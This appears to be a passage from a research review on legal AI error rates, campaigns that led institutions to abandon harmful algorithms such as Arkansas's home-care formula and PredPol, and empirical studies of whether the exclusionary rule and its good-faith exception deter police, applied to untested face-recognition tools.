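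Williams cites one study in which general-purpose chatbots answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law wrongly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Those rates are for particular products at one moment, so a lawyer can't use them to predict how this year's version will handle a brief on New York landlord law. Citation-checking software doesn't solve the problem yet either. In a 2026 test on briefs with planted errors, the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

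Lawyers have reliable error rates for one kind of tool, the software that searches millions of documents in large lawsuits for those that one side must hand to the other. People can label a sample of the documents and calculate what share of the relevant ones the software found. Courts have accepted such software for over a decade on the basis of these measurements. Williams credits computing researchers with devising the methods, in collaboration with lawyers. The test is fairly cheap because the set of documents is fixed and a person can say whether each one is relevant. Legal arguments have no comparable set of right answers, so tools that produce them are more expensive to test, and a duty to know the error rate would not reduce that cost.

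The study analyses what official documents call for, not what lawyers do, and some large firms may have tested their tools thoroughly without sharing the results. The study also covers only one state. Williams is arguing for a research programme, which gives him a reason to stress the gap, but the state bar had already admitted to it. The record also fits the prediction that institutions do what a checker can see, because a judge can see a signature certifying that a review took place but not how good the review was.

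### Forty campaigns to stop an algorithm

Surveys and document studies can show how often institutions skip a test, but not what makes them give up a tool. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines the second question by comparing 40 algorithms that critics had tried to stop. By early 2024, 24 of the campaigns had ended in abandonment, which the paper defines as a decision by the people in charge to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of harm it did or might do. The other 16 algorithms were still in use.

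The researchers started with cases they knew from earlier research. They read every incident posted before January 2024 in three public databases of AI harms, asked activists and academics for more, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. From this pool they picked cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. They stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new kinds of events. Sixteen of the 40 campaigns took place outside the United States.

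Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for helpers who visit disabled people at home. Human assessors used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. The state replaced their judgment with an algorithm called RUGS, which severely cut most recipients' hours. One recipient wrote to ask the state to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessment. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

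State officials resisted, and recipients, legal advocates and journalists worked for three years before a state court invalidated the system and Arkansas gave it up. Officials then had to rush to set up another way of allocating care. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut. Hundreds of others who were similarly affected got nothing, and interRAI, the organisation that developed the algorithm, paid none of the settlement.

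The Arkansas case shows that a remedy can end the use of a tool without leading anyone to validate it. Johnson and colleagues report that American courts found the Arkansas and Idaho home-care algorithms in breach of laws on due process and administrative procedure. Those laws govern how an agency makes decisions and don't set an acceptable error rate. The settlement was a weak deterrent because few victims collected money and the developer paid nothing.

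### From discovery to death

Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. The first is discovery, when people learn that an algorithm exists or does harm. This can take a long time. Pittsburgh began using software to predict where crimes would happen in February 2017, and the public found out in October 2018, when the researchers who had worked on it published a paper.

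In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence. Missouri published its plan for a new home-care formula before using it, and a coalition of legal-aid groups and researchers had home-care nurses fill in the assessment for 1,200 patients. The results showed who would lose care. The exercise is the study's closest example of a local test before use, although the formula's opponents organised it.

Critics then disseminate their findings through the press or social media. Dialogue follows, in which the tool's owner answers them or refuses to. When an activist posted screenshots of an eating-disorder charity's chatbot recommending calorie counting, an executive of the charity accused her of lying. The charity shut the chatbot down two days later.

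In the fifth phase, the owner decides whether to repair the algorithm, leave it alone or drop it, though a court or legislature can take that choice away. After the independent studies of its sepsis model, Epic rebuilt the model and recommended that each hospital train the new version on its own patients' data.

The last phase, death, is often incomplete. Most owners never reconsidered the decisions the algorithm had already made. In 2020, however, British exam boards withdrew every grade an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. Some algorithms also stay in use under another name. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker, which had contracts with dozens of other American cities, renamed itself Geolitica.

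### What sped up the decision

Campaigns against consumer products succeeded faster than campaigns against tools that institutions use on other people. A chatbot's users can see its mistakes and post them online, but a person scored by an agency may not know the score exists. The same lack of knowledge keeps a falsely listed suspect from suing.

It also mattered how much else depended on the algorithm. The charity could switch off its chatbot in an afternoon, but Arkansas couldn't stop allocating home care. Johnson and colleagues suggest that owners plan and budget for a fallback before they start using a tool, which would make a bad one easier to give up.

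Early public notice, as in Missouri, access for outside auditors, and press coverage all helped. Oregon had been piloting a tool to screen child abuse reports for four years when the Associated Press published a story about racial disparities in such tools. Two weeks later, the state decided to drop the tool. Even an owner's sales pitch could help critics, who could argue against a stated purpose such as cutting care costs.

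Courts were slow and expensive by comparison. The lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement. The researchers found that new laws banning a kind of algorithm took far less time than lawsuits under older laws. These comparisons come from reading timelines, not from statistical tests, and the factors are hard to separate. Lawsuits may look slow partly because people sue over entrenched government systems, which would be hard to remove by any means.

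### What came before the decision

The study's printed case list doesn't mark which 24 algorithms were abandoned, but its descriptions and the main text make clear that somebody stopped or barred the algorithm in 21 cases. The table sorts those 21 cases by the last important event before the decision.

| Event before the decision | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism, after which the owner or user stopped | 9 | Twitter's photo cropping; the eating-disorder chatbot; the Korean chatbot Lee-Luda; Meta's Galactica; Oregon's child-abuse screening; British exam grades; Missouri's home-care formula; face recognition at the Rite Aid drugstores and, through the company Clearview, at the New York police |
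| Court ruling or settlement | 6 | Home care in Arkansas and Idaho; teacher ratings in Houston; Dutch welfare-fraud detection; face recognition in the São Paulo metro; police data analysis in the German state of Hesse |
| New statute or city ban | 3 | Face recognition in San Diego and Somerville; crime prediction in Pittsburgh |
| Minister's intervention | 1 | New Zealand's child-abuse risk model |
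| Buyer let the contract lapse | 1 | PredPol in Los Angeles |
| Regulator's order | 0 | |
| No outside pressure reported | 1 | Amazon's recruiting tool |

Some of these placements are debatable, because publicity also preceded most of the court rulings and bans. Regulators also played some part. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, but a Reuters investigation had already led the company to stop three years earlier. None of the descriptions mentions a purchasing rule that a tool failed to meet.

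The researchers found many of their cases in databases of publicly reported incidents and chose ones with plenty of public documents, so publicity precedes almost every outcome in the sample. The results therefore don't establish that publicity works best, or that a campaign has a 60% chance of success. Publicity also preceded many failures. For example, Jordan still used an algorithm to decide which poor families get cash assistance after Human Rights Watch had investigated it and several large news outlets had covered the findings.

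A purchasing rule or audit that works well may never produce a public incident. If a hospital tests a model, finds it useless and declines to buy it, no database records the event. The sample therefore misses the successes of remedies meant to act before harm is done. It also misses undetected bad tools, so nobody can calculate what share of harmful algorithms any remedy stops.

The count of abandonments is also generous, because Johnson and colleagues treat a product as abandoned if at least one customer gave it up, which is why they include PredPol. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and the researchers suspect that money or shareholder pressure sometimes played a part that isn't in the public record.

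In the recent British cases at Essex Police and the Home Office, by contrast, an official test came before the public criticism. Both institutions changed their systems without a court order but kept using face recognition, so a study that counted only abandonment as success would record both cases as failures.

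## Before-and-after studies of the exclusionary rule

Police searches look much easier to study than the campaigns against algorithms, which ended at different times and for different reasons, in places with little in common. In June 1961, *Mapp* imposed the exclusionary rule on about half of the American states at once; the other half already had it. A researcher can compare the police before and after that date, or between the two groups of states.

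Nobody counted illegal searches before 1961. An officer who searches someone unlawfully and finds nothing has little reason to record it. In *Is the Evidence in on the Exclusionary Rule?*, Geller (1981) argues that research has not settled whether the rule works because of this gap. Researchers have had to rely on what police departments and courts do count, such as arrests, warrants and seized guns, and then argue about what those numbers mean for searches.

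### Cincinnati before and after *Mapp*

Oaks chose Cincinnati because *Mapp* was an Ohio case, which local police would have heard about, and because the city's police kept unusually thorough records. He compiled figures from 1956 to 1967 for narcotics, weapons and gambling offences, in which the evidence usually comes from a search. If the police had been relying on illegal searches and stopped after *Mapp*, arrests and convictions for these offences should have dropped.

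Convictions for narcotics and weapons offenses did not fall after *Mapp*. The police seized about as many guns, knives and drugs in the 18 months after the decision as in the 18 months before. Gambling convictions did fall, from an average of 771 a year before *Mapp* to 308 after it. But the police began cutting back on gambling raids in 1959, two years before the decision, and made fewer each year through 1962. Raids fell from an average of 242 a year to 73. Seizures of betting slips, and of cards and dice for use as evidence, fell by about 40%, which is close to what one would expect from the drop in raids.

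The Cincinnati police kept separate records of property they wanted as evidence and property they simply confiscated. Confiscations of cards and dice fell much further, from 127 per six months to 23. Oaks thought *Mapp* might be part of the reason, although this decline also seemed to have started earlier. Such an effect would be strange, because the loss of evidence doesn't threaten an officer who never planned to use it in court.

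Oaks admitted that these figures were inconclusive, but he still concluded that courts should drop the rule for searches and let victims collect damages from officers or their employers instead. He pointed to Canada, where he had heard that such lawsuits kept the police in check. Canon (1974), in *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, later asked police and defence lawyers in Vancouver about this, and nobody could remember a successful suit in recent years.

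The Cincinnati study has two weaknesses. The city's police made fewer than a hundred narcotics arrests a year, so a moderate change would have been hard to see. More seriously, arrest counts don't show whether the searches were lawful. Detectives who start getting warrants may arrest just as many dealers as before, so Oaks's flat arrest figures could reflect either complete obedience to *Mapp* or none. Cincinnati's detectives did start getting more warrants. Michael Ban, a political scientist whose figures Canon reprints, found 7 search warrants in the city's records for 1960 and 100 for 1963.

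### Drugs that fell to the ground

Law students at Columbia University used a more revealing kind of record, the reports in which New York police had to say how they discovered the evidence in each narcotics arrest. The students read these reports for all misdemeanour narcotics cases in two six-month periods, one just before *Mapp* and one just after. How police found the drugs matters legally because an officer who goes through a man's pockets without good reason has searched him illegally, but if the man throws a packet of heroin on the pavement, the officer can pick it up and arrest him.

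Oaks reanalysed the students' figures. The most striking are for the Narcotics Bureau, the force's specialist drug squad. The last two rows of the table show the percentages multiplied by the number of arrests.

| Narcotics Bureau | Six months before *Mapp* | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 1,468 | 726 |
| Drugs hidden on the person | 35% | 3% |
| Drugs dropped or thrown to the ground | 17% | 43% |
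| Arrests with drugs hidden on the person | about 510 | about 20 |
| Arrests with drugs dropped or thrown | about 250 | about 310 |

Most of the change in the percentages came from arrests that the Bureau stopped making. "Hidden" arrests fell by about 490, while "dropped" arrests rose by only about 60. This doesn't fit very well with mass perjury, in which detectives would have searched pockets as before and then sworn that the drugs had fallen to the ground. The students concluded that over half of the Bureau's earlier arrests had rested on illegal searches and that its later ones were legal. Oaks accepted the figures as some evidence for the first claim but saw no support in them for the second.

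The results for uniformed officers look worse. These officers made 316 arrests before the decision and 330 after it, but the share with drugs hidden on the person fell from 31% to 9%, while the share with drugs in plain view more than doubled. It is natural to suspect that officers were making the same kinds of arrests and lying about how they found the drugs. The students suspected this, as did the two judges and two prosecutors they interviewed.

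Some police and prosecutors gave Oaks another explanation. An officer without a warrant could rush at a suspect, hoping to make him panic and throw away the drugs. The officer's report would then be true and the arrest legal. If so, the rule did change police behavior, though the people they rushed at may not have felt any better protected.

Arrest reports alone can't separate these explanations, because the officers whose conduct is in question wrote them. In a follow-up recounted by Canon, Sarah Barlow, who helped gather the data, found that police also reported fewer discoveries of drugs in plain view inside private homes, which she took as a sign that they were searching fewer homes. It is harder to invent a lawful reason for being in somebody's living room than for being on a pavement, so the rule may have worked better where lying was harder. It didn't end the lying, however, and one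 judge later remarked that to believe the police, you had to think that people in poor neighbourhoods never shut their doors.

### What suppression motions measure

Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, used Chicago court records to test whether the exclusionary rule deterred illegal searches. He reasoned that if it did, fewer defendants would ask courts to suppress evidence over time. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of narcotics and gun defendants who asked for suppression rose instead, and he concluded that the rule had little effect.

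Spiotto's study has no "before" period, because Illinois had adopted the exclusionary rule in the 1920s. The number of motions to suppress evidence also depends on defence lawyers as much as on the police. Lawyers and prosecutors told Canon that motions had increased considerably since the mid-1960s, and many said that lawyers now filed them almost automatically, regardless of merit.

The motions to suppress that judges granted are better evidence, and in Chicago they count heavily against the rule's power to deter. Oaks found that on twelve sample days in 1969, 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of those charged with carrying a concealed weapon went free after a judge suppressed the evidence. Chicago's police had by then worked under the rule for more than forty years.

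Chicago wasn't typical, though. Its prosecutors didn't review charges before the first hearing, so every bad search came before a judge. In Washington, where prosecutors reviewed each case first, judges granted suppression to only 4% of narcotics defendants and 1% of weapons defendants in felony cases. Prosecutors had already dropped some of the cases that a judge would have thrown out, so these low rates don't show that Washington's police behaved better. Canon asked prosecutors and public defenders across the country how often judges granted motions to suppress evidence. In 39 of 65 cities, they said 10% of the time or less, and in only one did they say more than half.

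### Searches that were never meant for court

Oaks argued that exclusion can only influence an officer who wants a conviction, which may explain why police keep making searches that judges reject. Police also search people to take weapons and drugs off the street, to harass gamblers, or to keep order, and a search achieves these purposes before anyone goes to court.

He had some numbers to support this. In one jurisdiction, police arrested 3,000 women for prostitution over six months and prosecutors charged 75 of them. In Cincinnati before *Mapp*, confiscations of cards and dice outnumbered seizures for evidence by about three to two. Critics alleged that Chicago's police carried out vice raids in ways that guaranteed a successful motion to suppress, which would make the raid itself the punishment.

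In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a case about stopping and frisking people on the street, the Supreme Court conceded that the rule is "powerless to deter" police who have no interest in prosecuting or will give up a prosecution for some other goal. *The Exclusionary Rule Cases* quotes this passage. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick saw this when he spent more than a year observing police in a single city, where officers took more care over legality when an arrest was more important.

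Even an officer who wants convictions may lose little when a judge suppresses his evidence. Oaks looked for police agencies that disciplined officers or held back their promotion because of suppressed evidence, but found none.

### Canon's fourteen cities

Canon thought that critics were about to get the exclusionary rule abolished based on evidence from two or three unusual cities. He collected arrest figures from 14 cities that had not had the rule before *Mapp*, and Baltimore's figures were very different from Cincinnati's.

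| Arrests | 1959 | 1960 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics, Cincinnati | 59 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Narcotics, Baltimore | 239 | 502 | 275 | 314 |
| Weapons, Cincinnati | 216 | 237 | 189 | 202 |
| Weapons, Baltimore | 1,452 | 1,559 | 1,031 | 1,120 |
| Gambling, Cincinnati | 699 | 858 | 369 | 500 |
| Gambling, Baltimore | 577 | 623 | 467 | 328 |

Canon called the drop in Baltimore arrests spectacular and found it hard to explain by anything but *Mapp*. His case is good for weapons but less convincing for narcotics, where arrests had doubled in 1960 and remained higher after the fall than in 1959. The decision also seemed to have a significant effect in Buffalo, Philadelphia and perhaps Akron. Four cities resembled Cincinnati, and the remaining five had mixed results. Canon had a low opinion of arrest counts as a measure, but he argued that with data from 14 cities instead of one,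 nobody could use them to declare the rule a failure.

Canon's figures on search warrants are more persuasive, because the rule is meant partly to make police get warrants. Boston's police obtained 267 warrants in 1960 and 940 in 1963, though the number fell to 574 the next year. Minneapolis had gone several years in the 1950s without issuing any. By 1973, the 80 cities that answered Canon's question estimated an average of 440 a year. In Los Angeles, the number rose from 207 in 1968 to 999 in 1972.

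Much of the later growth in warrants came from the boom in illegal drugs. Officials who reported an increase attributed 55% of it to drugs, on average, and 24% to court rulings. Canon replied that drugs explain why police made more searches but not why they sought warrants first. That seems right, although it leaves open whether illegal searches fell, since police can get more warrants and still conduct other searches illegally without one.

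Canon's best evidence concerns a narrower rule. In *Chimel v. California* (1969), the Supreme Court held that police who arrest someone at home may search only the area within that person's reach, not the whole house. Canon asked police departments about their current policy on such searches and their policy five or six years earlier. The share that limited officers to the suspect's immediate surroundings had risen from 28% to 85%. Thirty-eight departments said they changed their policy because of court decisions, and no department gave another reason.

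This comes close to observing institutional deterrence directly, since police departments rewrote their rules after a court threatened to exclude evidence. But fewer than half of the 131 departments on Canon's list returned the questionnaire, and a department that still searched whole houses had little reason to admit it. Officers also ignore written policies, as the face-recognition arrests showed. Canon knew that policy might not match practice, but doubted that officers in a quasi-military organisation would lightly disregard their orders.

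An earlier survey, conducted by Stuart Nagel in 1963, had similar results. He wrote to a police chief, a prosecutor, a judge, a defence lawyer and a civil-liberties official in every state, and 113 of the 250 replied. In the states that *Mapp* had forced to adopt the rule, 75% thought that police had become more law-abiding in their searches since 1960, compared with 57% in the states that already had it. This suggests that most of the perceived improvement would have happened anyway. In the newly bound states, 43% also believed that police searches had become less effective, against 9% in the other states. These are opinions, but respondents noticed a drawback as well as a benefit.

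### Asking the officers

By the 1980s, researchers had begun to question officers directly. In *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, Orfield (1987) interviewed narcotics officers in Chicago, the city whose court records had served as the main evidence against the rule. He reported effects on training, the use of warrants and supervision. Interviews can show why a department changed its procedures, which counts of motions cannot, but they rely on officers' accounts of their own good behaviour. Exclusion should also work best on narcotics officers because their cases depend on physical evidence, whereas a patrol officer who searches a teenager on the street has much less to lose.

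Deterrence also requires officers to know what the law forbids. *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule* (Heffernan and Lovely, 1991) surveyed officers in four police departments in the north-eastern United States, asking them whether various searches described in a questionnaire were lawful. Even extensively trained officers answered incorrectly about a quarter of the time, which is about half the error rate expected from guessing. Real searches may be easier or harder to judge than the ones on the questionnaire, but officers have to judge them faster.

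Some officers also said on the questionnaire that they would carry out a search they believed to be illegal. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to understate such things. Heffernan and Lovely recommended more training and direct penalties for officers, but they didn't want courts to abandon exclusion. They called it the "least undesirable remedy" for violations that are not egregious, and opposed a general good-faith exception for officers' mistakes.

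The results of these studies support arguments both for and against the good-faith exception. The threat of losing evidence can't influence an officer at the moment he honestly misreads the law, so punishing the mistake seems pointless. But his department decides how much training he gets, and if courts forgive honest mistakes, it has less reason to pay for a course that would prevent them.

### Did crime rise?

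In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, Atkins and Rubin (2003) compared crime in the 24 states on which *Mapp* imposed the rule with crime in the 24 that already had it. If the decision made police give up effective searches, crime should have risen more in the first group.

Atkins and Rubin estimate that crime rose under the exclusionary rule, with increases ranging from 3% for larceny to 30% for assault. Most of the effect was in smaller cities. They attribute the rise to police shifting from searches to methods that police considered less effective. The result is awkward for both supporters and opponents of the rule. Opponents can cite the additional victims as a harm of the rule, but only if they accept that it changed what police did, which many of them had denied.

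The comparison is better than a simple before-and-after study because it removes the effect of national trends, such as the rise in crime across the United States in the 1960s, which would show up in both groups of states. *Criminal Justice, Local Democracy*, a law-review critique of a book by the legal scholar William Stuntz, argues that crime had been low before 1960 because of social conditions, not because defendants had few procedural protections. If those conditions changed faster in the states without the rule, Atkins and Rubin's estimate of *Mapp*'s effect would wrongly include the resulting difference in crime.

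It is also puzzling that assault increased the most, because Oaks had pointed out that motions to suppress are rare in assault cases, where physical evidence matters less. Oaks found no drop in weapons seized in Cincinnati, and weapons arrests fell in only some of Canon's 14 cities. That is weak support for explaining a 30% increase by saying that police found fewer illegal guns and knives and more people used them. The finding about smaller cities still deserves attention, because Oaks, Spiotto and Canon all studied large ones and could have missed an effect elsewhere.

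### How many cases the rule costs

Researchers have found it easier to measure how many prosecutions fail because of the rule, since prosecutors and courts keep records of those. In 1982, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, claimed that the rule had a major impact on felony arrests in California. Thomas Davies reworked the numbers in *A Hard Look at What We Know* (1983) and found that the impact was small.

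Most of the disagreement was over the denominator the institute had used. Its study suggested that prosecutors rejected about 30% of drug arrests because of illegal searches, but that was roughly the share of rejected drug arrests in which the search was the problem. Davies divided by all drug arrests and got 2.4%. A brief to the Supreme Court contained a worse error. It reported that 71.5% of California drug cases had been rejected, when 71.5% was the share of rejected arrests that were for drugs.

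| Where | Share of cases affected by illegal searches |
|---|---|
| Federal cases, General Accounting Office (1979) | Prosecutors declined 0.2% of felony arrests; motions succeeded in 1.3% of prosecuted cases |
| California, Davies | Prosecutors rejected 0.8% of felony arrests; at most about 2.35% lost at all stages |
| California drug arrests, Davies | Prosecutors rejected 2.4% |
| California arrests for other offences, Davies | Prosecutors rejected less than 0.3% |
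| Mid-sized counties, Nardulli's earlier study | 0.69% lost |
| Chicago, 1983–84, Nardulli | 1.77% lost |

The Chicago figure comes from *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Nardulli, 1987), which examined 2,759 criminal cases. It differs sharply from the picture in 1969, when Chicago judges threw out a third of narcotics cases, because Oaks studied the courts that handled vice offences and counted the three crimes in which suppression was most common. Nardulli looked at criminal cases more generally. People in the courts did not consider most of the cases he found lost to be serious, and many of the defendants had already spent about as long in jail as they would have if convicted.

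Prosecutors can still win a case after a judge suppresses evidence. In the federal study, which the General Accounting Office carried out for Congress, about half of the defendants who won a motion to suppress were convicted anyway. Bandes (2018) cites a study of prosecutions based on search warrants. Judges suppressed evidence in slightly less than 5% of those cases, and prosecutors still won convictions in 70% of the cases with suppressed evidence.

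The rule frees few guilty people, as its supporters say, and most of those are drug offenders. But a low suppression rate does not show that police search lawfully, since officers may lie well or local judges may dislike the rule. Ban found almost universal hostility to the rule when he interviewed officials in Boston and Cincinnati in the 1960s. The low rate also means that the penalty is seldom imposed. An officer who made fifty felony arrests in California could expect to lose about one case because of an illegal search.

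Davies adds that losing some of these arrests did not harm law enforcement. The statistics count botched investigations together with arrests that police made to harass someone or seize his drugs, with no thought of a trial.

### Departments learn more than officers do

*Liberals, Conservatives, and the Exclusionary Rule* (Sunderland, 1980) reports that Canon, after reviewing the research in 1979, wrote that it supported neither a universal "yes, it works" nor a "no, it doesn't work". That is still a fair summary, and recent work has been more theoretical than empirical. *The Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Garoupa and Mungan, 2020) uses an economic model to show that more exclusion could even lead to more searches. For instance, a squad that needs ten good cases a month may search more people if judges reject some of its searches. The model also includes police who harass suspects instead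 of searching them legally, and it shows that a court which ignores this possibility will exclude too much evidence. Geller had suggested a better test, in which the rule would change in some places and stay the same in others. The nearest thing to it came in 1984, when the Supreme Court relaxed the rule by creating the good-faith exception.

Most of the signs of deterrence concern departments. Police forces began to get warrants, rewrote their policies after *Chimel* and, according to the officers in Orfield's research, changed their training and supervision. The discouraging evidence is mostly about individual officers, who misjudge the law, sometimes break it knowingly, face no discipline when evidence is excluded and may lie about where they found the drugs. This division isn't clean, because a department's policy is easier to observe than an officer's conduct and easier to fake. In *Why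 Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule*, Christopher Slobogin argues that exclusion does a poor job of deterring departments too.

If exclusion does work mainly through departments, untested software is a better target for it than street searches. A patrol officer has seconds to decide whether he may open a bag, whereas the chief and a few senior staff can decide whether to validate a face-recognition system without that time pressure and with lawyers available. They make that choice once, and an officer can then comply by using the tools on an approved list.

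The form of the ruling would matter. *Chimel* gave departments a one-sentence limit they could copy into a manual. A court could do the same for software by refusing output from any tool that nobody has tested on images like those the police use. A ruling that one match in one case was unreliable would give departments much less to copy. The ruling would also have to reach the people who buy the software. Spiotto found that Chicago's courts and prosecutors gave police little feedback about questionable searches, although the feedback was improving.

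However, testing is harder to adopt than warrants were. A warrant takes an officer a few hours and lets him keep the evidence in that case, but a department has to pay for a test before the test saves any case. Leaving the software out of the police report is cheaper than testing it. An officer who got a name from a face search could write that he had received a tip, much as some New York officers may have written that the drugs fell to the ground. Barlow's finding gives some hope, because a computer can log each search, and a log is harder to explain away than the bare pavement where drugs were said to have fallen. The log only helps if the department keeps it and the defence gets to see it.

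Oaks's other limit applies fully to software. Police use some tools to decide where to patrol or whom to watch, and may never want to prosecute anyone based on the output. In those cases they lose nothing if a court would exclude it, and neither does a hospital that uses an untested sepsis alarm to care for its patients.

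## Court data on the good-faith exception

The Supreme Court left state courts free to reject the good-faith exception under their own constitutions, so the exception came close to the test Geller had suggested.

The exception matters for untested AI tools because most mistakes with them are honest. A detective who arrests someone after a face search usually believes the match, and a judge may have believed it too. If honest belief is enough to keep the evidence admissible, the threat of exclusion gives the department little reason to test the tool.

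### From *Leon* to *Davis*

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police used an informant's tip about drug sales to get a search warrant and found plenty of evidence. But their application hadn't shown probable cause, so the judge should have refused it. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence anyway. The officers had done what the law requires, so the Court saw no misconduct to deter. The Court also doubted that excluding the evidence would make judges more careful, because they have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds.

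*Illinois v. Krull* (1987) extended this reasoning to statutes. An Illinois law let police inspect car wrecking yards without a warrant. The Court admitted evidence from one such inspection even though a federal court later struck down the law. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a court clerk failed to record that a judge had cancelled a warrant, and an officer arrested a man on it. The Court admitted that evidence too. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), officers followed precedent that let them search a car after handcuffing the driver and her passenger, Willie Davis, and putting them in patrol cars. The Supreme Court changed the rule while Davis's case was on appeal, but it held that excluding the evidence would deter only "conscientious police work".

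*Herring v. United States* (2009) is an awkward case because the police themselves made the mistake. An officer asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant out for Herring, and a police clerk found one in her database. By the time she discovered that it had been cancelled months earlier, the officer had stopped Herring's car and found drugs and guns. The Court admitted the evidence. It held that exclusion requires police conduct deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and blameworthy enough to justify losing the evidence, meaning "deliberate, reckless, or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence". A single outdated record did not meet that standard. A department that runs thousands of searches on software it has never tested is more likely to qualify as systemically negligent.

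### What police did after *Leon*

The justices in *Leon* were guessing how magistrates (the judges who issue many warrants) and police would react to the exception. Justice Brennan, dissenting, expected magistrates to take less care once nobody would review their decisions, and police to include only the bare minimum in their warrant applications. The majority thought magistrates might take more care. Justice Blackmun voted with the majority but wrote that the Court would have to reconsider the exception if police compliance with the Constitution changed materially.

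The Justice Department's research arm commissioned *The effects of U.S. v. Leon on police search warrant practices*, in which Uchida, Bynum and colleagues reviewed all 2,115 search warrant applications that police made in seven cities in the first three months of 1984, before the ruling, and the same months of 1985, after it. They also telephoned police and prosecutors in 30 other places. They found no effect of *Leon* on the number or content of warrants. Police and prosecutors had not changed their policies, and motions to suppress had not become rarer or less successful.

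This null result is weaker evidence than the study's 37 cities might suggest. Only seven of the cities had warrant data, and only two of those were in places whose courts had adopted the exception. In one of the two, warrants rose by half, which the researchers attributed to new street drug teams. Uchida, Bynum and colleagues (1986) write in the study's final report, *Effects of United States v. Leon on Police Search Warrant Policies*, that the highest courts of just eight states appeared to have adopted the exception and that patrol officers had little awareness of the ruling. The ruling could hardly have changed much by the following winter, and the researchers thought a larger effect might come later.

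Gulati, Knight and Levi (*In the Absence of Scrutiny*, 2013) revisited Brennan's prediction that magistrates would become careless after *Leon*. Officers must report what they find in a search, so if judges had become careless, more searches should have come up empty. The reports were too hard to sort into successes and failures, so the researchers relied instead on about thirty interviews with federal magistrate judges, which gave no sign that scrutiny had risen or fallen. That is weak evidence, since few judges would admit to skimming applications. But the interviews did suggest that judges treat probable cause more as a legal formula than as an estimate of how likely the police are to be right, and a judge who thinks this way may never ask how often a face search is wrong.

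### How often courts use the exception

Tokson and Gentithes (2025) made the first large count in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*. With a team of students, they read every available American decision from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021 that mentioned a motion to suppress or the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Courts ruled on suppression under the Fourth Amendment in 1,161 of these 5,531 cases.

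| | All courts | Federal courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rulings | 1,161 | 567 | 594 |
| Court discussed the exception | 18.4% | 28.0% | 9.3% |
| Court applied the exception | 12.7% | 21.7% | 4.0% |

The gap between federal and state courts may exist partly because some states reject the exception under their own constitutions, and partly because federal cases more often involve new surveillance technology, which judges may hesitate to rule on. The exception matters much less in state courts, which hear most cases brought by local police.

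Police had relied on a warrant in 115 of the 147 cases where a court applied the exception. They had relied on a statute in 15, a precedent in 12 and a mistaken record in five.

In 29.9% of the 147 cases, the court admitted the evidence without deciding whether the police had acted legally, as a federal court in New Mexico did in *United States v. Tolbert* (2018). Federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind other judges, skipped the question in about half of their good-faith cases, and trial courts did so in about a fifth. If enough courts do this, police can use a technique for years without learning whether it is lawful.

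The 12.7% figure could overstate or understate the exception's effect. In most of the 147 cases the court also ruled on the legality of the search, and if it found the search lawful, the defendant would have lost without the exception. But lawyers may not file motions that the exception would defeat, and those unfiled motions can't be counted. Tokson and Gentithes conclude that they have probably understated the effect. They also note that criminal defendants have little to lose by filing a weak motion, which should make this selection problem smaller than in civil lawsuits.

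Courts applied the exception in 9.6% of suppression rulings in July 2015, 15.8% in July 2018 and 13.6% in July 2021. Three months are too few to establish a trend, and July 2018 was unusual. The Supreme Court had decided *Carpenter v. United States* nine days before the month began, and rulings that excused reliance on a statute rose from none in the 2015 sample to 11 in the 2018 sample.

### A reward for moving early

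*Carpenter* held that police need a warrant to get records of where a person's phone has been. Tokson collected the 399 decisions that applied it up to March 2021. Courts resolved 155 of them, or 38.8%, under the good-faith exception. In most of these 155 cases, the area's federal appeals court had not approved warrantless phone tracking. Police had relied instead on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute written with early email in mind, which doesn't mention phone locations.

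Tokson and Gentithes argue that the good-faith exception rewards police for adopting new technology early and using it aggressively. Superiors judge detectives by the cases they clear and prosecutors by their convictions. If police wait for a court to approve a new technique, they lose cases in the meantime. If they start at once and can point to an old statute or ruling that arguably covers it, they can keep the evidence they collect before a court tells them to stop. For example, most federal appeals courts let police justify secret GPS trackers by citing Supreme Court rulings from the 1980s about radio beepers, which officers had to follow from nearby.

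The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how long the grace period can last. After a 2019 bank robbery, Virginia police got a warrant requiring Google to search its records for phones near the bank. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. In June 2026, the justices held that getting such data is a search, but they did not rule on the exception. Justice Alito complained in dissent that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the ruling will probably not help Chatrie. Police had used the technique thousands of times a year, and it was obsolete before the Court ruled on it because Google had moved the data onto users' own phones. Still, the officers in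 this case did ask a judge first, which is what the exception is meant to encourage.

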